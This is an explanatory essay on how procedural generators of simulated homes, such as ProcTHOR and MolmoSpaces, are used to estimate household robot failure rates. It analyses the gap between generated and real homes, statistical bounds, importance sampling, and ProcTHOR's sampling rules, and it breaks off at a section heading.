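# Procedural home generators as substitutes for real homes in estimates of robot failure rates

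## What a robot's failure rate in homes refers to

A procedural home generator is a computer program that produces simulated houses, with rooms, furniture and small objects, by following rules and making random choices. Researchers use these programs to train and test household robots because a computer can run a robot through thousands of simulated kitchens in the time it takes people to prepare a few real ones. The failure rate from such a test is the share of attempts that failed. How well it predicts failures in real homes depends on how closely the generated houses match the houses people live in, including how common each kind of house is.

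The claim that a robot "fails in 2% of homes" is incomplete unless it specifies the homes, the task, where the robot and objects start, and what counts as a failure. The homes could be studio flats in Tokyo or farmhouses in Iowa, and the task could be finding the sofa or emptying a dishwasher. A failure could mean dropping a plate, taking an hour over the job, or needing a person to step in. Changing any of these can change the failure rate, even if the robot stays the same.

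A robot said to fail "in 2% of homes" might work perfectly in 49 homes out of 50 and never work in the fiftieth, or it might fail once in every 50 attempts in every home. Both cases average to a 2% failure rate over all homes and attempts, but a buyer would want to know which one applies.

In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published a result of nearly this form. Its humanoid robots completed 56% of their trials in 30 homes where they had never trained, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, so they failed in 44%. All 30 homes were in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports, and the robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. Figure counted a partly finished task, such as a half-made bed, as a failure. The company reported these results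 itself, without independent review. They cover these three chores in one well-off part of California, and the 44% would probably have been different with twice as many toys on the floor.

Definitions of failure vary. In *MolmoSpaces*, a large collection of simulated interiors for testing robots (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), a robot succeeds at picking up an object once it has lifted the object by one centimetre, and at opening a fridge once the door has moved through 15% of its range. These thresholds are reasonable for comparing robots, but they are a poor guide to how often a household would be satisfied, since a person who wants the milk needs the door open wider. The same team found that small changes in the wording of the instruction or in the robot's initial pose sharply reduced the success of some robots. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, assesses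 a robot's success rate separately from how well its skill carries over to new environments and objects, which helps prevent a good score in a familiar room from being taken as a score for homes in general.

### Policy, simulator and base distribution

A *policy* is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns a robot's camera images and other readings into actions. A failure rate applies to a policy, so the same machine running a different policy counts as a different robot. In Figure's own comparison, a model first trained on the company's data on human behaviour completed 56% of trials, while an otherwise similar model without that training completed 9%.

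A *simulator* is a program that computes what the robot's cameras would show and how objects would move when the robot touches them. The policy receives the computed images and returns actions, and the simulator then computes what happens next.

The *failure rate* is the probability that a policy fails a stated task, averaged over a stated population of homes. The *base distribution* is the probability distribution over homes, layouts and objects used to compute this average, so it determines how much each kind of home counts. (A *layout* is a floor plan together with the positions of the large furniture.) Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time in small flats and 6% of the time in large houses. With the same robot and the same two kinds of home, the failure rate is 2% if four homes in five are small flats and the rest are large houses, but 3.5% if the two kinds are equally common.

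A *procedural generator* makes new simulated homes from rules and random choices. In *Infinigen Indoors*, Raistrick, Mei and colleagues (2024) contrast this with sculpting scenes by hand or scanning real ones, and point out that randomising the rules' parameters gives endless variations. The rules and random choices together fix a base distribution of homes, whether or not the programmer intended one. If the program makes a large house one time in five, large houses carry a fifth of the weight in any failure rate computed with it. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), who built the generator ProcTHOR, present the ease of changing the mix of house sizes as an advantage. It is an advantage for training a robot, but it makes a forecast failure rate depend on the mix the user chooses.

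A simulated failure rate can therefore be wrong in two ways. The *distribution gap* is the error from simulating the wrong mix of homes, and the *fidelity gap* is the error from simulating a given home with inaccurate physics or images. *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example of poor fidelity from the institute's earlier simulators, which treated an object as grasped once it came inside a sphere around the robot's gripper. Better physics fixes that problem but does not correct for a generator that makes too few cramped kitchens.

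### Counting failures in real homes

A company could instead estimate the failure rate by testing its robot in real homes, but it would need a large sample. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% and the company tries the robot once in each of 30 homes. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.98^30, or about 55%. To estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the company would need about 750 homes, drawn at random from the population it wants to describe.

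Running 750 attempts is feasible in a laboratory. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that combines simulated and physical tests, a full round of the physical part took 202 minutes for 18 tasks with ten trials each, or a little over a minute per trial. At that pace, 750 trials would take about 14 hours. But those trials ran on one prepared platform, with a standard procedure for putting the objects back. In homes, each new data point requires another home, its owner's consent, and someone to bring in the robot and put the towels back in a heap.

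Few studies run nearly that many trials, even in the lab. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which describes a farm of cheap robot arms for testing policies in parallel, attributes this to the operator's work of arranging, resetting and scoring every attempt, which limits many studies to a few dozen trials on one robot in one lab. With so few trials, a real improvement is hard to tell from noise, and unreported choices, such as the lighting or the objects' starting positions, can inflate the success rate. *X2Real* (2026), another benchmark, attributes the limit to the number of robots and test environments a group has available.

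Choosing trials more cleverly reduces testing effort somewhat. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to pick the next trial they expected to teach them most about the policy. Over 2,331 physical trials, this typically took at least 20 to 40% less effort than random testing. But the experiment covered only three tasks and three varying factors, and homes vary in many more factors.

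Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem, with even rarer failures. But their cars can record ordinary traffic on public roads with cameras and other sensors. The recordings show how often a cyclist swerves or a lorry cuts in, so developers can recreate these situations in a simulator in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. The recordings are skewed towards the places where owners send their test cars, but they count real events. Household robotics has no comparable record of homes. Deitke and colleagues list autonomous driving among the fields that large datasets have transformed, and add that researchers who train agents to act in simulated or physical spaces have few large interactive datasets.

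The obstacles to collecting and sharing data from homes are mostly not technical. *机器人进家门？* (辰聪, 2026), a Chinese column on home robots, notes that homes are intensely private and that companies treat the data they do collect as a core asset and don't share it. Home robots may eventually gather this data as they work. The company 1X hopes to learn from the homes of people who buy its humanoid NEO, but sharing data is voluntary, and owners can mark rooms such as the bedroom or bathroom as off limits, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* in the Czech magazine SMARTmania. NEO's early-access price is $20,000, while 69% of the more than a thousand American consumers in a survey cited by 辰聪 would not pay more than $5,000 for a home robot. Data from NEO's owners would therefore describe the homes of people who can afford the robot and like gadgets, and might leave out rooms such as bathrooms.

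Scanned homes come closer to what is needed. A *scanned home* is a 3D reconstruction of a real interior made with cameras or depth sensors. The best-known collection, HM3D, has 1,000 of them, but only 216 have object labels, according to *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (Khanna, Mao and colleagues, 2023). A scan is also a single fixed surface, so a robot can drive through the home but cannot open a drawer or pick up a cup. Scanned homes can therefore serve as a standard for judging generated ones, but they cannot replace them in most tests of household work.

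### Making homes up

Researchers who want large numbers of homes with movable objects have to invent the homes, which they do in four main ways.

One method is sampling by rule. ProcTHOR starts from a *room specification*, a hand-written description of which rooms a house has, their relative sizes and how they connect. It then generates a floor plan, doors, furniture and small objects at random within its rules. If a new object would collide with something, the program discards that position and tries another. *Sceniris* (Shang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) lists this method as rejection sampling. Deitke and colleagues made 10,000 houses this way in an hour on one workstation.

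Infinigen Indoors instead arranges rooms by search. The user writes constraints, such as that chairs should stand symmetrically around the table and appliances should have free space in front of them. A solver then repeatedly makes random changes to the room and mostly keeps those that satisfy the constraints better.

In other systems a language model writes the layout. *HOLODECK* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to generate a floor plan, a list of objects and relations between them, such as a coffee table in front of a sofa. A separate algorithm then finds positions that fit. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) uses three AI agents. A designer proposes changes to the scene, a critic scores them, and an orchestrator decides when to stop.

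The last option is to have people draw the homes. The Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD) contains 211 houses drawn in a web tool for interior design, mostly by estate agents re-creating real houses.

HSSD is not procedural, but it belongs here as a comparison. People drew each of its 211 houses and would have to draw any new one. Unlike ProcTHOR's houses, they copy real ones, and they consist of separate digital objects that a researcher can move, add or delete, which a scan does not allow. Khanna and colleagues built HSSD to find out whether a robot learns more from a few faithful houses or from many generated ones. It is not a random sample of housing, since it contains only what the agents happened to draw.

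Each method determines how common a given home is in a different way, and none started from a count of real homes. The frequency depends on the rules and the weights on the room specifications in ProcTHOR, and on the constraints and the path of the search in Infinigen Indoors. In Holodeck and SceneSmith, it depends on the prompt and what the language model learned in training. In HSSD, it depends on the habits of the people who used the drawing tool.

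### 230,000 interiors

Testing in such homes is growing quickly. Ai2 released MolmoSpaces in February 2026 with more than 230,000 simulated interiors, and Kim and colleagues recommend it for testing policies at a scale that physical trials cannot reach. About 122,000 of the interiors are rule-generated houses of the ProcTHOR type. A language model laid out another 110,000, many of which are museums, hospitals, cat cafés and other places that aren't homes. The rest are 120 hand-designed single rooms and one careful copy of a real kitchen.

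Kim and colleagues' test cases are not meant to match how often each kind of interior occurs in real homes, although they write that simulation allows testing "across the full distribution of environments a robot might encounter". They balance the cases to get as much variety as possible in objects and scenes, so a rare object can count for as much as a common one. They also make sure that the robot is able to solve every case, and they remove loose objects that stop a drawer or door from opening, though such objects do block drawers in real homes. Each task has about 2,000 test cases, enough to estimate a 2% failure rate to within about 0.6 of a percentage point, but that precision applies only to this mix of interiors.

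MolmoSpaces is still a useful benchmark. Its main use is to show which of two policies is better, and Kim and colleagues report that its scores agree closely with real-world results on this. Predicting the failure rate itself accurately is harder. Agreement between the failure rate predicted in simulation and the rate observed in reality is called *calibration*, and a test can rank every policy correctly while putting all of their failure rates too low.

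Pfaff and colleagues state that SceneSmith's scenes should reflect the distribution of real interiors. They also ran a simple pick-and-place policy in 100 of these scenes, which language models generated to suit four chosen tasks. The policy succeeded in 16%, a failure rate of 84%. Applying such a rate to real homes requires knowing what a failure probability means when a generator supplies the homes, and how to check those homes against the ones people live in.

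## What a failure probability computed under a generator means

The distribution gap and the fidelity gap can both make a failure rate computed in generated houses differ from the rate in real homes. We can use a little algebra to work out how much each contributes.

### Two averages and the gaps between them

Let h stand for one home in full detail, including the floor plan, the furniture, the objects lying about and the robot's starting point. Let s(h) be the probability that a given policy fails its task in a simulation of h, and r(h) the probability that it fails in the real h. These are probabilities because the same robot in the same kitchen can lift the cup at one attempt and drop it at the next. The generator makes a home like h with probability G(h), and a home picked at random from the real population is like h with probability R(h). Adding up over all homes (the sign Σ) gives the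 generated rate p_G and the real rate p_R:

p_G = Σ G(h) · s(h)

p_R = Σ R(h) · r(h)

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) define the target of a robot test as an average, like p_R, over the situations a robot meets in the real world. They admit that assuming a distribution over these situations is somewhat unrealistic, though common in robotics.

A third rate links the two. It is the rate at which the policy would fail in simulated copies of real homes, in their real proportions, or Σ R(h) · s(h). Subtracting it and adding it back gives

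p_R − p_G = Σ R(h) · (r(h) − s(h)) + Σ (R(h) − G(h)) · s(h)

The first sum is the fidelity gap, which is the difference in failure probability between each real home and its simulation, averaged over the real mix of homes. The second sum is the distribution gap, which is the change in the average simulated failure probability when the mix of homes changes from the generator's to the real one.

Suppose a policy fails in 1% of generated houses, in 2.2% of simulated copies of real homes and in 3% of the homes themselves. The distribution gap is then 1.2 percentage points and the fidelity gap 0.8. The gaps can have opposite signs. If the simulated gripper slips too often while the generator makes too few cluttered rooms, the errors may cancel, so that p_G matches p_R by luck. The two could easily differ for another policy or in another country.

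Computing the middle rate requires a simulated copy of each home in a sample of real homes. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write the copying as a function that takes a real set-up and returns the matching simulated one. They did this for a table top, which has much less to copy than a whole home. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph.

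The fidelity gap depends on the policy as well as on the physics engine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) separates the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well a given policy does in each. A policy that tolerates slightly wrong friction or lighting can have a small performance gap even in a mediocre simulator. The fidelity gap also depends on how failure is defined. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an *objective gap*, in which a success in simulation would not count as one in reality. For example, a test may pass a part that reaches the right depth in its slot but would not hold there. This belongs to the fidelity gap in the formula because r(h) and s(h) then count different events. The survey uses "distribution gap" for training that missed the objects or rooms the robot later meets, whereas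 the distribution gap in the formula is a fault in the test.

An average can also hide large errors in particular homes. If the simulator greatly understates failure rates in dark rooms and greatly overstates them in bright ones, the fidelity gap may be near zero. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) therefore recommends reporting the distribution of the discrepancy between simulator and reality across scenarios instead of one average error.

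Learning theorists met the same problem with classifiers, such as a spam filter that learned from one group's mail and then has to work for a new user. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves that a classifier's error in the new domain is at most its error in the old domain, plus a distance between the two distributions of inputs, plus the average difference between the two domains' correct answers. In lecture slides on a related bound, Tian (2024) calls the distance "covariate shift" and the difference in answers "posterior drift". With homes in place of emails and failure probabilities in place of correct answers, covariate shift corresponds to the distribution gap and posterior drift to the fidelity gap.

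### How far apart the two rates can be

Assume for now a perfect simulator, so that r(h) = s(h) and only the distribution gap remains. The *total variation distance* d between the generated and the real mix is the largest difference between the shares that the two mixes give to any set of homes. If 30% of real homes and 25% of generated ones have a galley kitchen, d is at least 5%. A failure probability lies between 0 and 1, so moving 5% of the homes from one kind to another can change the average by at most five percentage points. In general,

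|p_R − p_G| ≤ d

This is informative for a policy that fails often. Pfaff and colleagues' simple pick-and-place policy failed in 84% of their generated scenes, so with a distance of 5%, its real failure rate would be between 79% and 89%.

The bound is nearly useless for rare failures. With p_G = 0.1% and the same distance of 5%, p_R can be anywhere from 0 to 5.1%. It is 5.1% if the generator omits 5% of real homes, in which the policy always fails, and replaces them with houses in which the policy never fails. It is zero if the one generated house in a thousand where the policy fails is of a kind that doesn't exist among real homes. To guarantee that p_R is at most twice p_G, d would have to be 0.1% or less, so the generator would need to get the share of every possible set of homes right to within a tenth of a percentage point.

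Nobody could directly measure d, the total variation distance between real and generated homes. Ben-David and colleagues, whose theorem uses twice this distance, note that it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. They also consider it too strict because it counts differences that don't affect the errors in question. If real and generated homes differed only in that the real ones had skirting boards, d would be 100%, but a robot that ignores skirting boards would fail equally often in both.

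Their remedy is a weaker distance that counts only the differences a chosen family of classifiers can detect. A researcher can estimate it by training such a classifier to tell the two kinds of home apart. With 1,000 homes of each kind, 95% confidence and a family of classifiers with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of only 10, their formula gives a margin of error of about 1.13 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is a worst-case guarantee and the actual error would usually be smaller, but even HM3D has only 1,000 scanned homes.

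Another bound shrinks along with p_G. Suppose that no kind of home is more than w times as common in reality as under the generator, so that R(h) ≤ w · G(h) for every h. Each term in the real average is then at most w times the matching term in the generated one, and

p_R ≤ w · p_G

With w = 3 and p_G = 0.1%, the real rate is at most 0.3%, a far more useful limit than 5.1%.

The difficulty is that w has to cover every kind of home, however specific. Suppose ten independent features, such as a baby gate, a pet bowl and a loose rug, each appear half as often in generated homes as in real ones. Homes with all ten are then 2^10 = 1,024 times as common in reality as among generated homes. Such homes may be too rare to matter much, but w must still be at least 1,024.

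The ratio bound fails when the generator never produces a kind of home that exists, because G(h) is then zero while R(h) is not, and no finite w is large enough. The strongest bound still available is p_R ≤ u + w · p_G, where u is the share of real homes that the generator cannot make and w bounds the ratio for the rest. If u is 1% and p_G is 0.1%, the real rate can be about eleven times p_G, even if the generator produces all the other homes in the right proportions.

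An invented example gives a sense of scale. Say that 20% of real homes have a step between two rooms and that a generator builds every house on one level. A policy fails 5% of the time in homes with a step and 0.1% of the time elsewhere, and the simulator is perfect. No generated house has a step, so p_G = 0.1%. The real rate is

p_R = 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 1.08%

which is almost eleven times as high. About 93% of the real failures happen in homes with a step, and the test contained none of them.

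A fifty-fold difference between two kinds of home is plausible for a policy that learned by copying human demonstrations. *Physical AI* explains that an early mistake takes the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where its next action is worse, so errors compound. The survey cites a result by Ross and Bagnell that, in the worst case, the excess cost grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple it.

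Adding a few houses with steps would help. If the generator put a step in 1% of its houses, p_G would rise only to 0.149%, but w would be finite, at 20, and the ratio bound would put the real rate at 3% or less. That limit is almost three times the true rate, but without any houses with steps there would be no limit. The test would also include some of the failures that matter.

### Larger samples and better-chosen samples

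Simulated houses are easy to generate in large numbers, so a tester can make the uncertainty around p_G very small. Suppose an improved policy completes its task in all of 10,000 generated houses. If p_G were 0.03%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on p_G is therefore about 0.03%. This bound accounts only for the chance error from testing 10,000 of the generator's houses instead of all the houses it could make.

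The upper limit gives no information about p_R, the failure rate in real homes. If the improved policy still fails 5% of the time in the 20% of real homes with a step, and never fails in the others, its real failure rate is 1%, more than 30 times the upper limit. Testing it in a million generated houses without a failure would lower the limit to 0.0003%, but the real rate would still be 1%.

Measuring p_G still takes a large sample when failures are rare. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of plain random runs needed as roughly 1/(p · ε²), where p is the failure probability and ε is the relative error the tester will accept. For a failure rate of 0.1% and a relative error of 10%, this comes to 100,000 houses.

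*Importance sampling* reduces the number by testing mostly in difficult houses. The tester draws houses from another distribution Q, which contains more of the difficult ones, and multiplies each failure by G(h)/Q(h) to undo the favouritism:

estimate of p_G = (1/N) · Σ fail(h_i) · G(h_i) / Q(h_i)

N is the number of test houses, h_i is the i-th house from Q, and fail(h_i) is 1 if the policy failed in that house and 0 otherwise.

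For example, suppose 2% of a generator's houses have very crowded floors, and the policy fails in 5% of these and never elsewhere, so p_G = 0.1%. A plain sample of 10,000 houses contains about ten failures, and the estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.03 percentage points, a third of the rate itself. If half of the 10,000 test houses have crowded floors instead, the sample contains about 250 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the estimate is still 250 × 0.04 / 10,000 = 0.1%, but its standard error falls to about 0.006 points. Plain sampling would need about 250,000 houses to match that.

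But the 2% in the weight comes from the generator. If 10% of real homes have floors that crowded, the real failure rate is 0.5%, and the weighted test has only given a more precise estimate of the generator's 0.1%. Importance sampling reduces the variance of the estimate under the base distribution the tester chose, but it doesn't correct for differences between that distribution and real homes.

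Importance sampling also requires that Q be able to produce everything the base distribution can produce, according to the university notes *Further Variance Reduction Methods*. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, warns that the method can turn an intractable problem into an easy one but can also give infinite variance. The estimate becomes unreliable when Q rarely produces something that is common under the base distribution. If only one test house in 1,000 had an ordinary floor, each such house would carry a weight of 0.98/0.001 = 980. In a run of 10,000 houses, a single chance failure in one of them would add 9.8 percentage points to the estimate.

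The weights could in principle close the distribution gap. If R(h) replaced G(h) in the numerator, the same test runs would estimate the failure rate in the real mix of homes, apart from the fidelity gap. This requires a measured R, which nobody has, and a generator whose probabilities can be calculated, which only some designs allow. Reweighting also cannot account for homes that never appear in the test. Mahboob and colleagues observe that roboticists usually apply the formula to physical trials and use the simulator mainly to find a good Q.

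### A base distribution fitted to traffic data

O'Kelly and colleagues set out to estimate, in simulation, the probability that a self-driving car comes dangerously close to a collision on a motorway. They wrote that such a number is "only meaningful insofar as the base distribution" of road conditions and human driving can be estimated.

They therefore took videos of real traffic on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, from a public US Department of Transportation data set and trained neural networks to imitate the drivers. Because one network would have given them only one style of driving, they trained several and fitted a normal distribution to the networks' parameters. Each simulated run could then draw a fresh set of drivers, some of whom might brake harder or change lanes more often. Five cars with drivers drawn this way shared about two kilometres of simulated road with the car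 under test.

Even here the data supplied only part of the base distribution. O'Kelly and colleagues chose the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds by hand, using hump-shaped curves over fixed ranges (10 to 20 metres per second for speed), and they call the resulting distribution "postulated". The driving behaviour came from one road, Interstate 80 in Emeryville, so their accident probability applies to traffic like that, starting from conditions the researchers thought reasonable.

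They added importance sampling to this base distribution, using an algorithm to search for a good Q. The search learned to box in the car under test and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%. For a policy that steered mainly by laser sensor, sampling from Q produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling and cut the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16. At the strictest danger threshold, both methods gave an estimate of 0.0020% from 100,000 runs, with a standard error of 0.0009 percentage points for the weighted runs and 0.0014 for the plain runs.

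The weighted estimate was not always as close to the truth as its standard error suggests. At a looser threshold it was 0.108%, while 1.3 million plain runs gave 0.133%, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. That could be chance, or the weighting may have missed some of the dangerous runs.

Badithela, O'Kelly and colleagues write that the larger problem with simulation-based tests of this type is the difficulty of modelling the real distribution of environments, which can bias the guarantees. The designers of home generators had no counterpart to the videos of Interstate 80, so they had to assume the whole base distribution or leave it to a language model.

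### Four readings of p_G

Someone who reports a failure rate from generated houses may mean it as a forecast, a benchmark score, an expression of the designer's beliefs about homes, or a by-product of looking for failures. The same number can be justified under one of these readings but not another.

A failure probability computed under a generator is a good forecast of p_R only if both gaps are small compared with the failure rate itself. A generator that roughly resembles real housing may meet this condition for a policy that fails half the time. But if a policy fails once in 1,000 attempts, omitting a kind of home that makes up 1% of the housing stock can make the forecast badly wrong. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the real success rate exceeds a threshold, given the simulated success rate. This requires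 knowing how likely the simulated rate would be if the real rate were above the threshold, which in practice means having results for earlier policies both in simulation and in the real world.

Even a method that corrects simulated results with real trials, such as Badithela and colleagues', gives a failure rate only for the population those trials come from. They acknowledge that they assumed their 120 objects approximate the real distribution, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

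As a benchmark score, p_G is the policy's result on a given collection of houses. Anyone with the same houses can check it, and it needs no connection with real housing for that purpose. But users of benchmarks expect the policy that does better in the test to do better in reality. A common measure of how far this holds is the *mean maximum rank violation*, which *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* lists. For each policy, the tester finds the largest difference in real success between it and any policy that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. A score of zero means that the simulation put every pair in the right order.

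Even with a perfect simulator, testing on the wrong mix of homes can rank policies in the wrong order. In another invented example, policy A fails 1% of the time in tidy homes and 20% in cluttered ones, while policy B fails 4% of the time in tidy homes and 10% in cluttered ones.

| Share of cluttered homes | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 5.2% | A |
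| 23% | 5.4% | 5.4% | equal |
| 60% | 12.4% | 7.6% | B |

If 20% of the generator's houses are cluttered but 60% of real homes are, the benchmark ranks the worse policy first, and the mean maximum rank violation is 4.8 percentage points. The two policies tie when 3/13 of homes, about 23%, are cluttered, so a real share of 25% would be enough to reverse the ranking from a generator set to 20%. Few designers could justify their choice of clutter share to within five points.

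The ranking of two policies holds under every mix of homes only if one does at least as well as the other in every kind of home. Testers can look for this by reporting failure rates separately for tidy and cluttered homes. *Physical AI* recommends stratifying the evaluation by condition to diagnose a distribution gap. Separate rates would also let a landlord or insurer who knows particular homes better apply different weights.

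A designer might instead say that p_G is how likely she thinks failure is in a home she has not seen. Probabilities can measure belief as well as frequency, and she can assign one even if she is unsure of the mix of homes. If she thinks the share of homes with a step is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40%, her average is 20%, and she should expect a failure rate of 1.08% for the policy in the earlier example.

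This reading is only as good as the match between the generator and its designer's beliefs, and designers choose distributions for other purposes, such as variety. The mismatch is clearest when a generator gives some kind of home probability zero. If a generator never produces steps, for example, this reading implies that its designer is certain no home has one, though any designer would know that some do.

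A belief about homes can also be challenged by asking its owner to bet on it. Mahboob and colleagues use betting to estimate real performance. Before each real trial, the tester uses simulated results to stake a fraction of an imaginary fortune on whether the next real result will be above or below the running estimate. The fortune grows if the simulator provides useful information, and they show that even a systematically wrong simulator can do so. A designer who intends her generator to express her considered opinion about housing could accept similar bets on what the next real home will contain. She would then need to list in the generator's documentation which bets she would take.

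People who use a generator to look for failures can ignore most of these objections. If a policy drops every glass it picks up from a wet draining board, its developers will want to know, however few homes have one. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system for testing robot policies before deployment, looks for failures in this way. It varies physical properties such as friction and mass, and concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure to map it. O'Kelly and colleagues likewise argue that their search finds dangerous situations efficiently even when the base distribution is inaccurate.

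The generator then only needs to be able to produce the difficult homes, and the simulation has to be good enough for the failures to recur in reality. If a cup falls through a shelf because of an error in the physics engine, the fault is in the simulator. The number of failures found depends on how hard the testers looked, so 500 failures in 1,000 deliberately difficult houses do not mean that the robot's failure rate is 50%. Developers with limited time must still decide which failures to fix first. O'Kelly and colleagues criticise tests that search for any crash at all because the results do not reflect how likely each crash is. For a household robot, that likelihood is the share of real homes in which each failure would occur, which has not been measured.

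## How ProcTHOR samples a house

The appendix to Deitke and colleagues' ProcTHOR paper describes the generator step by step and gives the probabilities for most of its random choices. Some of these probabilities come from counting objects in rooms that 3D artists had modelled for earlier simulators. For a few others, the appendix refers loosely to real housing without citing data. Most are the researchers' own judgement of what looked right. These choices still matter in 2026 because many of the interiors in MolmoSpaces are ProcTHOR-style houses.

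### Floor plan, doors and ceiling

ProcTHOR first picks one of 16 room specifications for homes with one to ten rooms. Each specification is a tree. For example, a four-room specification might have the bedroom and bathroom on one branch and the kitchen and living room on the other. The two rooms on a branch must connect to each other, and so must the two branches. Each room also has a growth weight, which sets its approximate share of the branch's floor area, so a bedroom with a weight of 3 and a bathroom with a weight of 2 get about 60% and 40%.

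Deitke and colleagues wrote the specifications by hand and gave each one a sampling weight, but they don't list the weights or relate them to housing statistics. For a robot that would compete in HM3D's scanned homes, which are mostly large, they sampled a second set of 10,000 houses with four to ten rooms each. Every room in both sets is a bedroom, bathroom, kitchen or living room, so there are no narrow hallways for a robot to turn around in.

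The size of the house depends on its number of rooms, n. In most specifications the program picks the length and the width separately and uniformly from the whole numbers of metres between 3√n − 1.5 and 3√n + 1.5, with a minimum of 2. For four rooms that means 5, 6 or 7 metres. It then cuts rectangles out of the corners to make the outline less regular, about 2.5 on average in a four-room house, and divides the rest into rooms according to the growth weights. Finally it multiplies every length by a random factor between 1.6 and 2.2.

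That last step more than triples the floor area on average. A four-room house grows from 36 square metres to about 131, or roughly 100 after the corner cuts, which is large for a one-bedroom home. Deitke and colleagues scaled the houses to give the robot more room to move, and capped the scale factor at 2.2 because larger values often left too much empty space. The floor area therefore reflects what suits the robot and what looked right to the researchers.

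Doors depend on the specification and some hand-set probabilities. Between a kitchen and a living room, the program chooses a fully open connection or an empty door frame with probability 0.375 each, and a doorway with a door with probability 0.25. Connections between other rooms always have a door, because it would be odd for a bathroom to be in full view of the next room. The door can be anywhere along the shared wall and can open either way. If two open doors would collide, the program draws again. Another door leads outside and always stays closed.

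For the ceiling, Deitke and colleagues do appeal to real housing. They write that they chose the minimum and the mean height from the typical height of an American apartment. The formula is

height = 2.5 + 4.5 · Beta(1.25, 5.5) metres

where Beta(a, b) is a random number between 0 and 1 with an average of a/(a + b). The mean height is therefore 3.33 metres, and about 63% of the houses have ceilings above 3 metres. The common eight-foot ceiling, at 2.44 metres, is just below the minimum. Ceiling height probably matters little to a robot that picks up cups, but even a number that started from real apartments ended up some way from them.

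The walls of a room have a 50% chance of being a solid colour, chosen from 40 paints that the researchers describe as popular in houses. Otherwise they get one of 122 textures, such as brick or tile. All rooms share one wall material in 35% of houses and one floor material in 15%. The view through the windows is taken from real places, but only two cities, because it uses 360-degree photographs from Seattle and San Francisco.

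### Furniture and walls

ProcTHOR furnishes a house using annotations that Deitke and colleagues attached to each type of object. Each type has a weight from 0 to 3 for each kind of room, which sets how likely it is to appear there. A fridge has a 0 for bathrooms, and a bed has a 3 for bedrooms, so nearly every bedroom has one. Other annotations determine whether the object can stand in a corner, along an edge or in the middle of the room, and whether a room can have more than one. The researchers chose these values themselves, and because they annotated types rather than individual objects, they covered 1,633 objects with only 108 sets of annotations.

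Some objects come in groups, such as a table with its chairs or a sofa facing a television. Each of the 18 groups has a fixed arrangement, with slots that the program fills with randomly chosen models. If the models collide, as when a chair's arms run into a low table, the program draws new ones.

The program fills each room in rounds. In each round it divides the free floor into rectangles and takes the largest one with probability 0.8, or otherwise picks one at random, favouring large ones. It then places an object or group that fits, removes that area from the free floor and starts again. The number of rounds comes from a fixed table:

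| Rounds of placement | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 7 | 86.5% |

Deitke and colleagues explain that this occasionally leaves a room with very few objects, as sometimes happens in real homes. They give no source for the percentages. The same table applies to a small bathroom and a large living room, and no room gets more than seven objects or groups on its floor.

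The program makes a separate draw for each room and furnishes it independently of the others. The chance that all the rooms of a four-room house get only one round is 0.005^4, or about one in 1.6 billion, so a set of 10,000 houses will almost certainly not include the home of someone who has just moved in and owns only a bed, a chair and a kettle. In real homes, the same people also use all the rooms. A home with a toddler tends to have toys in the living room, bedroom and bathroom, and a home whose owner can't throw anything away tends to be full throughout. Independent draws make such homes much rarer than they would be if the rooms varied together, even when each room has the right mix.

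The program also leaves space around the furniture, which Deitke and colleagues intended to be enough for a robot to always get past. An object in the middle of the room has a margin of 0.35 metres on every side, and an object at an edge or in a corner has 0.5 metres clear in front of it. These margins cannot overlap, so two separate pieces in the middle of a room are at least 0.7 metres apart, and two cupboards on opposite walls are at least a metre apart. Objects at the edge have their backs to the wall, and objects in the middle turn only in steps of 90 degrees, so no furniture stands at an angle to the walls.

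The program then adds windows, paintings and televisions to the walls. In each kitchen, living room and bedroom, it tries to place two windows with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.375 and none with probability 0.125. It tries to place an average of 2.25 paintings per room. If a room has no television yet, the program tries to hang one with probability 0.8 in a living room, 0.4 in a bedroom and 0.25 in a kitchen. ProcTHOR gives no source for these probabilities either. The television probabilities directly affect test results, since televisions are among the objects that robots have to find in these houses.

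### Clutter on surfaces

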